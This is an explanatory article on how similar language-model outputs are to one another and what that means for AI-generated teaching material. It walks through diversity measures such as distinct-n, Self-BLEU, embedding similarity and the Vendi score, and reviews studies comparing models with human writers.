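# Lack of diversity in language-model outputs and its consequences for generated teaching material

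## What it means for generated teaching material to lack diversity

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text in reply to a written request. Many teachers now use them to write exercises, lesson plans and comments on pupils' work. A set of these texts lacks diversity when the texts resemble one another more closely than texts that people would write for the same request. In a small example from *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) had three models generate 300 school mathematics problems. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-2 and Mistral AI's Mixtral, produced problems containing the same sentence, "A bag contains 5 red balls, 7 blue balls, and 3 green balls."

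The researchers mention this briefly, near the end of an appendix. Their study examined whether generated problems fit American curriculum standards. Six teachers wrote sample requests, which the researchers turned into ten templates and filled with randomly chosen standards to make 100 prompts for each model. They do not report how often two models' outputs coincided, but they suggest that the models may have memorised text from their training data. The models date from 2023 and are several generations old.

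Coincidence may also explain the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that identical answers are common when a request has few natural answers, and that people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" will also give matching answers. Coloured balls in a bag are common in probability problems, so two human authors could easily both choose them. The matching numbers are harder to explain by coincidence. If two authors chose each of the three counts independently, with every number from one to ten equally likely, all three would match in about one in a thousand pairs. Real authors have favourite numbers, so the true rate is higher, but measuring how much higher would require a human baseline, which is a large set of human-written problems for the same request.

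### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different answers.

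Suppose the text so far is "A bag contains 5 red" and the model gives "balls" a probability of 70%, "marbles" 25% and "counters" 5% (the figures are invented). A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread among them. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "balls" rises to about 88% and "counters" falls below 1%. At 2, the probabilities are roughly 54%, 32% and 14%. At 0, the software always picks "balls".

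Raising the temperature makes outputs somewhat more varied, but it never changes the ranking of the options. It also applies equally to every word, so a setting high enough to replace the bag of balls starts to break the grammar too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open requests at temperature 1. They compared the answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. When the researchers doubled the temperature and added a filter against improbable tokens, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that such answers score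 about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the first stage, pretraining, in which developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict text in this stage. The result is a base model that can continue a passage in the style of almost anything on the internet but does not reliably do what a user asks.

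Post-training turns the base model into something a teacher can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with example answers. In preference tuning, they make the answers that people like more probable, often with the help of a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. The sentence about the bag of balls may come from web pages that both companies collected or from a set of example answers that both used. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models.

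### Where variety can be missing

Diversity is a property of a set of texts, not of a single text. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites built with AI, gives the example of a population of one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates, which is still monotonous despite the outlier. Anyone who complains about sameness therefore has to specify which set they mean.

Teaching material can lack diversity within any of three sets. If a teacher asks one model for a probability problem thirty times, sameness among the answers is repetition within a model. If thirty teachers put that request to thirty different models, sameness among the answers is similarity across models. The largest set is all the material in use across schools, whether people or models wrote it, and a fall in its variety is homogenisation.

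A model's outputs can be repetitive without resembling those of any other model. If one model always sets probability problems with a bag of balls and another always uses a spinner, a teacher could double the range of scenarios by using both.

Real models have their own habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from five 2024 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier correctly identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Pairs of answers from the same model were also more alike, averaging 0.66 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, compared with 0.50 for pairs from different models.

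Models that the classifier can tell apart may still share much of their content. For example, they may both set problems about coloured balls. The classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone, so a habitual opening word can be enough to identify a model. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the answers, so some of the differences go beyond vocabulary.

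Diversity across schools also depends on how many teachers use a model and what they do with its output. If a hundred teachers all receive the bag-of-balls problem and print it unchanged, a hundred classes work on the same problem, but if each teacher replaces the bag with something from that week's lessons, the classes get a hundred different worksheets. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that when everyone who adopts AI works with the same agent, individual results improve and take less effort, but the diversity of the whole collection declines as adoption grows.

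Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, measured how much people's contributions affect the variety of AI-assisted writing. In two randomised trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. On embedding measures, the assistant's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. A bonus for originality made the AI-assisted advertisements more varied on six of seven such measures. The effect on stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Editing recovered only part of the lost variety, since the AI-assisted texts were still more alike on most measures than those people wrote alone.

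The participants were paid online volunteers who could earn a bonus, not teachers. A teacher using a model to save time may edit much less. But teachers also know their pupils, so they have reasons the volunteers lacked to adapt a problem. The trials show that how people use a model affects variety, but they don't establish how much variety would remain when teachers use one.

### What can vary in an exercise

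Two problems can differ in several ways, and some of them matter more to a pupil than others. Here are two that a model might produce:

> A bag contains 5 red balls, 7 blue balls and 3 green balls. Maya takes one out without looking. What is the probability that it is blue?

> A bag contains 4 red balls, 6 blue balls and 2 green balls. Omar takes one out without looking. What is the probability that it is blue?

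The answers are 7/15 and 1/2, but otherwise the problems differ only in the name and the numbers, so a pupil who has solved one has practically solved the other. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, remove this kind of difference before they compare texts. They replace every name with one placeholder and every number with a label for its type, such as "whole number", which makes the Maya problem and the Omar problem identical.

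Other changes go a little further. Replacing "balls" with "marbles" and "bag" with "pouch" would change the words. Opening with the question and giving the contents of the bag afterwards would change the sentence structure. A problem with a new scenario could state that Maya's bus came early 5 times, on time 7 times and late 3 times in the past 15 days, and ask for the probability that it was on time on a day picked at random. That looks like a new exercise, and it may be a better one for a pupil who finds balls in bags pointless, but the calculation is still 7 divided by 15.

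Now keep the bag and change the task:

> A bag contains 5 red balls, 7 blue balls and 3 green balls. What is the probability of taking out a blue one?

> A bag contains 5 red balls, 7 blue balls and 3 green balls. Maya says the probability of taking out a blue one is 1/3, because there are three colours. Explain her mistake.

These two tasks share a scenario and most of their words but differ in instructional form, the kind of work a task requires of a pupil. The first requires the pupil to divide, and the second to explain why three outcomes need not be equally likely. Tan and colleagues sort mathematics problems into nine such types, including computing a value, analysing someone's reasoning, and connecting two representations, as when pupils match equations to graphs.

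The same distinction applies to comments on essays, where the instructional form is the revision that a comment asks for. A pupil told to change "their" to "there" has nothing to think about, whereas a pupil asked how two contradictory paragraphs can both be true has to reconsider the argument. A model could phrase the spelling correction in fifty ways, and the pupil would do the same work each time.

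These kinds of variety can change independently, so a teacher learns little from hearing that material is "more diverse" without hearing in what respect. More diversity is also not always better. A practice sheet may deliberately repeat one instructional form twenty times so that pupils become quick at it, though a whole year of only computing would be harder to defend.

### Sameness compared with error, poor quality and copying

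Most checks on generated material look at one item at a time, so they find faults that an item has by itself. The main results of Lucy and colleagues on generated problems came from this kind of check. Experienced teachers judged that 52% of GPT-4's problems fully matched the standard in the request, compared with 35% of Mixtral's and 19% of Llama-2's. One problem was supposed to keep the total within 20 but involved 11 beads and 12 beads. A teacher can spot that fault by reading the problem, but can't tell from reading a sound exercise, such as one about a bag of balls, that the class next door has been given the same one.

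A set can thus lack variety even if every item in it is correct. Tan and colleagues tested this by discarding generated mathematics problems that were unclear, unsolvable or irrelevant to the unit before they measured diversity. They applied the same rules to problems from a published curriculum. Among the problems that passed, those from each of the six models tested were less varied than those written by humans. The filter also removes garbled problems, which can make a set look diverse because they differ from one another.

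Good teaching material can also lack diversity. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, published in 2024, in which raters found individual stories more creative when they were written with AI help, but those stories were also more similar to each other. Something similar could easily happen with worksheets. If a model offers every teacher in a town the same good problem, each worksheet may be better than what the teacher would have written, but the town may still end up with fewer kinds of problem.

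Plagiarism concerns the relation between a text and an earlier source. If Llama-2 and Mixtral did reproduce a memorised sentence, their bag of balls involves copying as well as sameness, but either can occur without the other. Thirty newly written problems may all involve coloured balls without copying any sentences, while thirty problems copied from thirty different textbooks would be plagiarised but probably quite varied.

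## Measuring diversity in a set of generated texts

Thousands of generated texts are too many to compare by reading, so a study of that size needs a calculation that expresses the diversity of the whole set as one number. Of the many available measures, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 that work on embeddings alone and found that they can give quite different results for the same data.

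A small invented example shows where the measures part ways. Two models each write six probability problems:

| Problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. Find the probability of red. | 5 | 3 |
| You roll a dice. Find the probability of an even number. | 1 | 1 |
| A spinner has 5 red and 3 blue sectors. Find the probability of red. | 0 | 1 |
| Rain fell on 9 of 30 days. Find the probability of rain. | 0 | 1 |

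The bag problems differ from one another only in their numbers. Model A's five use ten different ones, from 2 to 11.

### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "bag holds" is a 2-gram. Distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

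The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more variety. The single-word version comes from research on children's language, as Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) note in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*. Its use on generated text goes back to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" whatever the question.

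Model A's six problems contain 81 words, counting each numeral as a word. Of these, 27 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.33. But ten of the 27 are numerals. If all numerals count as the same word, Model A has 18 different words and its score falls to 0.22. Counted the same way, Model B has 25 different words out of 79, a score of 0.32.

The amount of text distorts this score. If model A wrote six more problems with the same mix, the word count would double to 162, the vocabulary would stay at 18, and distinct-1 would halve to 0.11. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compared news summaries by six models, found that every measure in this family was highly correlated with length. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing 40,000 n-grams at random from each set before counting.

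Texts that each use a rich vocabulary can still be similar to one another. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave 240 people an essay question and gave the same question to four ChatGPT models thirty times each. The models' essays scored higher than the people's on all six measures of lexical diversity, but thirty such essays could still make the same argument in the same order.

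Texts can also use different words to say the same thing. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with varied wording, keeping the content the same in some sets and varying it in others. In one set with little variety in content, the replies to someone asking what they had missed included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Distinct-n did not distinguish the two kinds of set. Human raters did so better than any automatic measure, though they struggled with sets of more than ten replies.

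Self-BLEU compares the texts with one another instead of pooling their words. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how much of a text's wording also occurs in a reference text. The version that Tan and colleagues use looks at runs of up to three words:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

Here p₁ is the share of the text's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ and p₃ are the shares for runs of two and three words, and b is a penalty that drops below 1 when the text is shorter than the reference. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) turned this score into a diversity measure called Self-BLEU. They score each generated text with all the others as references, then average the results. A Self-BLEU near 1 means almost all the wording recurs elsewhere in the set, so a higher value means less variety.

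If all numbers count as the same word, each of model A's bag problems has exact copies and scores 1. The dice problem shares 5 of its 11 words with them, 3 of its 10 two-word runs and 2 of its 9 three-word runs. That gives 0.31, which the penalty for shortness lowers to 0.24. Model A averages 0.87, and model B averages 0.70 by the same calculation. Model B's spinner problem scores 0.62 because it changes only three words of the bag problem.

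Self-BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Tan and colleagues average over pairs of texts, which gives model A a score of 0.75 instead of 0.87 because the dice problem is now in a third of the comparisons. Scores also depend on the number of texts, since each extra text is another chance of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that the *Texygen* paper leaves this number unclear. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) mentions that large sets are slow to process, since the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of texts.

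Syntactic measures detect repeated grammar. Software labels each word with its part of speech, then measures how often the same sequences of labels recur. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses file compression for this, because repetitive sequences shrink more. On one collection of news summaries, this score showed more differences between models and human writers than the other scores the paper compared. Guo and colleagues instead compare diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. The bag and spinner problems have the same structure throughout, so either method would count them as repetitive.

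### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding lets software compare texts that share few words. It can treat the list of numbers as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows then measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set of n texts, the usual summary is the average over all pairs:

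mean similarity = sum of the cosines of all pairs ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Six problems make 15 pairs. Suppose that two bag problems always score 1, as they would if their numbers were hidden, and that two problems with different scenarios always score 0.7. Model A has ten pairs of bag problems and five mixed pairs, so its average score is 0.90. Model B has three pairs of bag problems and twelve mixed pairs, so its average score is 0.76.

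An average doesn't show how similarity is distributed across the pairs. Model A's set includes a dice problem, but a set of six slightly different wordings of the bag problem, with every pair at 0.9, would have the same average. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same objection to studies that report only the mean.

Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to whether two texts share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the core idea of answers to 15 requests. When they compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that did not, the first pair had the higher cosine similarity in about 73% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

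Average similarity also becomes less sensitive as variety grows, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng describe in *The Vendi Score* (2022). If a large set divides evenly into groups of identical texts, and the groups have nothing in common with each other, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Each doubling adds less to the score than the one before.

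The Vendi score, which they propose instead, doubles at each step. The calculation starts from a square table that holds the similarity of every text to every other, and divides each entry by the number of texts. Such a table has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Roughly, each one is the share of the whole that lies along one independent direction of variation, and together they add up to 1. The score is

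Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which increases as the shares become more even. Taking the exponential converts it into a number of texts, so six identical texts score 1 and six with no similarity score 6.

If problems with the same scenario count as identical and those with different scenarios as completely different, model A's eigenvalues are 5/6, 1/6 and four zeros, which gives a Vendi score of 1.57. Model B's score is 3.46. With a more realistic similarity of 0.7 between different scenarios, the scores drop to 1.31 for model A and 2.02 for model B. Poorly chosen similarities therefore make the score unreliable.

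Many small differences can also add up to a misleadingly high score. The six wordings of the bag problem with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair have a Vendi score of 1.52, higher than model A's 1.31, though a teacher would probably prefer model A's set because it includes a dice problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect with effective rank, a closely related measure. When they had models write metaphors on twelve topics, "time" was the least varied topic by average similarity within each model but the second most varied by effective rank, because the small differences around its dominant image pointed in many directions.

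Su and colleagues tested how well the 21 measures rank sets of texts by diversity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one of three things at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. The Vendi score's rankings had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of mean similarity, did about half as well on these sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

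That advice may not carry over fully to teaching material. The test used single sentences from an encyclopedia, and some results changed with the embedding model. For example, mean pairwise distance detected extra topics poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. Because it is still the most common measure, much of the published evidence on language models depends on it.

### Counting labelled scenarios

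Researchers can also avoid embeddings by labelling each problem with its scenario and working out the share p of each label. The effective number of scenarios is

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is the Vendi formula with shares in place of eigenvalues. Model A's two scenarios have shares of 5/6 and 1/6, so its effective number is 1.57. Because the shares are so uneven, the two scenarios have the variety of little more than one and a half equally common ones. Model B's four scenarios have the variety of about three and a half.

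Ecologists use the same formula to count species. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. At one end is a plain count of the labels, 2 for model A and 4 for model B. Another Hill number is one divided by the chance that two random draws match, which gives 1.38 for model A and 3 for model B. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the whole family and notes that Hill numbers themselves ignore how similar the species are. If model B's weather problem were about tossing a coin instead, model B's effective number would still be 3.46, even though a coin problem is more like a dice problem than a weather problem is.

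The result also depends on how fine the labels are and on the rule for counting. Treating dice and spinners as one scenario, "games", lowers model B's effective number to 2.75. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors about time, some answers listed several metaphors, and counting all of them gave an effective number of 6.23. Among answers that gave just one metaphor, it was 1.86. Such figures are therefore safest for comparing sets that the same person or program has labelled by the same rules.

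Small samples limit the number of distinct scenarios that can appear. A set of six problems can contain at most six, even if the model would produce many more in the long run, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

### Separating variety within models from variety across them

A diversity figure pooled across models mixes variety within each model's outputs with variety between models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that each have the same 50 species. In one, every plot contains all 50, while in the other, each plot has a single species that differs from plot to plot. Counting species across the whole forest gives 50 in both cases, so telling the forests apart requires comparing plots. Models correspond to plots, so repetition within a model and similarity across models need separate figures.

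The twelve pooled problems include eight with balls, two with dice, one with a spinner and one about weather, which gives an effective number of 2.67. Averaging the two models' entropies, 0.451 and 1.242, and taking the exponential gives a within-model figure of 2.33. The ratio of the pooled figure to the within-model figure is about 1.15.

For two sets of equal size, the ratio of pooled to within-model diversity runs from 1 to 2. It is 1 if both models produce the same mix of scenarios, and 2 if they have no scenario in common, which follows from a property that Friedman and Dieng prove for the Vendi score. For example, if one model always uses balls and the other always uses a spinner, the pooled figure is 2 and the within-model figure is 1, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1.15 means that the second model adds little diversity.

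This scale works only if the entropies are averaged before converting to an effective number. Suppose that one model used balls in every problem and another spread its problems evenly over 100 other scenarios. Their pooled effective number would be 20. Dividing that by the plain average of 1 and 100, which is 50.5, would give a ratio below 1, even though the models have nothing in common. Averaging the entropies first gives an effective number of 10, and so a ratio of 2.

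The ratio compares the pool with a typical model, not with the best one. Model B alone has an effective number of 3.46. Mixing in model A's problems lowers it to 2.67, because they add no new scenarios and increase the share of problems about balls.

The chance that two problems share a scenario may mean more to a teacher. If each model keeps its current mix of scenarios, a new problem from model A and a new one from model B will both involve balls with probability 5/6 × 3/6 and both involve dice with probability 1/6 × 1/6, for a total of 16/36, or 44%. Two new problems from model A match 72% of the time, and two from model B 33%. A teacher who has one problem from model B is therefore more likely to get a repeat by borrowing from a colleague who uses model A than by asking model B again.

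### Masking, filtering and coding

All these measures can count differences that have no effect on a pupil. Tan and colleagues use three safeguards against this when they study mathematics problems and comments on essays.

A small language model, GPT-5-nano, masked the texts by replacing names and numbers with placeholders, and likely errors were then checked with a program and by hand. In comments on essays, the masking covered quotations from the pupil's text and any wording that the comment proposed. Masking makes human writing look less varied too. Self-BLEU for problems from a published curriculum rose from 0.39 to 0.60, so masked scores are comparable only with other masked scores.

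No masking rule fits every case. These rules mask names, labels, variables and numbers but not colors, so changing the balls in a bag to green and yellow would still count as new wording. They also hide some differences that matter, such as a bag with 0 red balls, which teaches the new idea that an event can be impossible.

Filtering removes unusable items, and even one of these can distort a score. If one of model A's bag problems had been a jumble of words, it would have needed its own label, and the effective number would have risen from 1.57 to 2.38 even though the teacher had one fewer usable problem. In the extreme case, Guo and colleagues point out, an untrained model that produces random words could have very high lexical diversity.

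Tan and colleagues had three language models judge each mathematics problem to decide which to remove. The researchers reviewed the 1,616 cases where the judges disagreed, and overruled the majority in 26% of them. Some judges had accepted problems that referred to missing diagrams or rejected sound ones that contained distracting information.

A filter can introduce its own bias. The judges of essay comments often marked down the kinds of human comments that models seldom write, such as personal praise or the terse "comma after to". If later checks didn't correct these errors, the filter removed some of the more unusual human comments. That would make the human set look less varied than it was and understate the difference between people and models.

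Coding by instructional form measures variety in form, which neither masking nor filtering can do. Each item gets a label for its form, and the effective number is then calculated from forms instead of scenarios. In all twelve problems in the example, the pupil has to compute a value, so the effective number of instructional forms is 1 for model A, for model B and for the two together.

Rewording changes nothing about this, but it has a large effect on word measures. Suppose that model A keeps one bag of balls and turns its other four bag problems into a pouch of marbles, a jar of beads, a box of pens and a drawer of socks. With numbers masked, the scores are:

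| Measure | Model A | Model A reworded | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher is more varied) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Effective number of scenarios | 1.57 | 1.57 | 3.46 |
| Effective number of instructional forms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reworded set scores the same as model B on distinct-1 and looks more varied on Self-BLEU, although five of its six problems are still about the chance of drawing a red object from a container. The scenario count stays at 1.57 only if the labeller groups the containers together, and would rise to 6 if each container had its own label. The number of instructional forms is 1 either way. Tan and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real output, where prompts for more variety increased the vocabulary far more than the range of task types.

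A set can also vary in instructional form but not in scenario. Six problems could all use the same bag. Three might ask for a probability, one for the error in someone's reasoning, one for a matching diagram and one for a judgement on whether a game is fair. That set would have an effective number of 1 for scenarios and 3.46 for instructional forms.

Coding items by type introduces its own errors. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the items, and its labels matched human labels for 88 of 100 mathematics problems. This agreement is high enough to show that one type dominates, but for a type that makes up only 1% of problems, a few wrong labels could double the count or reduce it to zero.

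Human judgements support defining variety by task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different, and compared their judgements with several automatic measures. Ratings from language models given instructions on what counts as a difference for each kind of task had a correlation of about 0.9 with the majority view, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and about 0.65 for vocabulary. The study covered 105 pairs and left out mathematical problem-solving because the raters lacked the background, so it is unclear whether the result holds for exercises like the twelve above.

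### Choosing a reference

A score for one set of texts can't be interpreted without a comparison. For example, GPT-5.2's mathematics problems in Tan and colleagues' study had a mean cosine similarity of 0.65 within a unit, before masking, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the similarity is high.

Unrelated texts are the weakest baseline for a similarity score. The problems score 0.65, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but any two texts about the same unit would also score far above that range, whoever wrote them. The comparison therefore shows little more than that the problems are on topic.

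A stricter comparison uses texts that answer the same request with different ideas, because they share a topic but not content. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between such texts, which is one reason they dispute a fixed threshold of 0.8 for calling answers alike. Compared with that level, 0.65 looks unremarkable. However, their figure comes from general requests, and it varied from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 requests for which a language model labelled the ideas. A level that suits metaphors about time may be wrong for problems about fractions, so each kind of request needs its own.

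For teaching, the most important comparison is with human texts written for the same request, since generated material would replace or supplement them. Problems from the human-written curriculum averaged 0.35 within a unit, and GPT-5.2's averaged nearly twice that for the same units and with the same embedding model. To keep the comparison fair, Tan and colleagues drew 20 random samples of the generated problems, each the size of that unit's human set, and averaged the results.

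A human baseline depends on whose writing it includes. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowd workers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use it. A curriculum avoids that risk, but the people who put it together could see which problems a unit already contained and avoid repeating them, whereas the models in the direct comparison were asked for one problem at a time. Thirty teachers who each wrote a problem alone might repeat one another more than a curriculum repeats itself. To find out what changes when those teachers use a model instead, the right baseline is the set of problems they would have written separately. Tan and colleagues' essay comments come closer to this, since 61 teachers wrote them.

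## How alike the answers of different models are

Adding a second company's model increases variety only if its answers differ from the first model's, and different models' answers to general requests overlap a great deal. Studies of this overlap have used creativity tests, metaphors, stories and everyday chatbot requests rather than exercises or lesson plans.

### Models and people on the same tests

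In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for everyday objects, here a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. Duke University's plain-language account of the research, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, gives doorstop, fly swatter and kindling as example uses for a book. In Forward Flow, participants start from a word such as "candle" or "snow" and write down the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

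Short answers, such as lists of words, suit this comparison because they can differ in little besides content. Longer answers, such as stories, can resemble each other merely because their grammar and phrasing are similar.

Models from one company may share training data and methods, so Wenger and Kenett used seven models from seven companies for their main comparison, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text and calculated its embedding. They then measured the distance between two participants as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a larger distance means less similar answers.

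| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. If the distances followed bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 2.2 would mean that two random people differ more than two random models do about 94% of the time. An effect size of 1.4 would lower that to 84%.

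Taken individually, the models' answers were generally no less original than people's. On a measure of how far answers depart from the prompt, the models scored slightly higher than people on the alternative uses task, higher on the divergent association task and lower on Forward Flow. A reader who saw only one model's answers would therefore have no reason to think them unoriginal.

Different models' answers were alike partly because they had many more words in common than people's answers did. Some models also use particular words very often. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists of unrelated words.

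The format of the answers could also have made the models look alike. In the first version of the alternative uses test, the instructions contained sample answers such as "fly a kite", and the models wrote longer phrases than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions twice, until models and people gave about the same proportion of one-word answers. The average distance between models rose only from 0.427 to 0.459. When, in their strictest check, they discarded every use longer than one word, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The effect size was 1.1, half what it had been but still large. About half of the original gap therefore depends on the longer answers, though it is unclear whether this is due to their phrasing or their extra content.

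Online participants may secretly use chatbots, which would make people look more alike than they are. Wenger and Kenett therefore compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common. The in-person group's answers were slightly more varied on the alternative uses test and slightly less varied on the other two, so an unusual group of participants is unlikely to explain the result.

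A bigger weakness is that the study compares only seven models. They make 21 pairs for each prompt, and each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can shift the average. The significance tests treat the pairs as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Still, the gap appears on all three creativity tests, and the journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), keeps the main conclusion.

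Models from different companies gave answers almost as similar as those of models from the same company. In a test with ten objects, the average distance between five versions of Meta's Llama was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between unrelated models. Instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers asked for bold and original answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576. Even asking for bland and generic answers raised it, to 0.492. Both figures are well below the 0.738 between people.

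### A hundred everyday requests

Jiang and colleagues took their 100 requests from real conversations with GPT-4 and had people confirm that each one was open-ended. These are more typical of what people ask a chatbot than a request for ten unrelated nouns. The larger collection they came from includes a lot of creative writing, but about 24% of its requests involve explaining a concept and about 24% involve developing a skill, which is closer to what a teacher might want.

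In the main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82 for every pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models tended to give answers especially similar to those of other companies' models, so how much variety a user gains by switching depends on the two models involved.

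Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked for a description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other answers, to a request for the motto of a social media page about success and wealth, were identical, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both came from versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so this match is weaker evidence that models from different companies answer alike. Answers also overlapped word for word when the researchers reworded a request. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such matches happen.

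Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the answers of different models overlap. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers were distinct from those of the others, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 random answers would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between these extremes, but it is hard to call it high or low without knowing the figure for 25 truly varied writers.

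The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025, as the public broadcaster KQED reported. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a detailed critique, based partly on answers that the original authors shared with them.

### How similar two different ideas look

Part of the critique rests on the finding that answers to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this in answers from 43 of the original study's models, using two methods to separate different ideas. For 50 requests, software grouped answers with similar embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they used idea labels from a language model, Claude Fable 5. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method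 and 0.70 with the second.

The table compares these pairs with those from the original study's test with a doubled temperature.

| Two answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From one model, same or different ideas | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by grouping | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by labels | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity.

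This remaining excess is evidence of repetition within a model, because both answers in each original pair came from the same model. Across models, average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with a median of about 0.7 for different ideas. The least similar models therefore give answers about as far apart as different ideas usually are, and the most similar models score only about 0.1 higher. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different sets of models and requests, but it still makes the embedding evidence for similarity across models much weaker than a score of 0.8 suggests.

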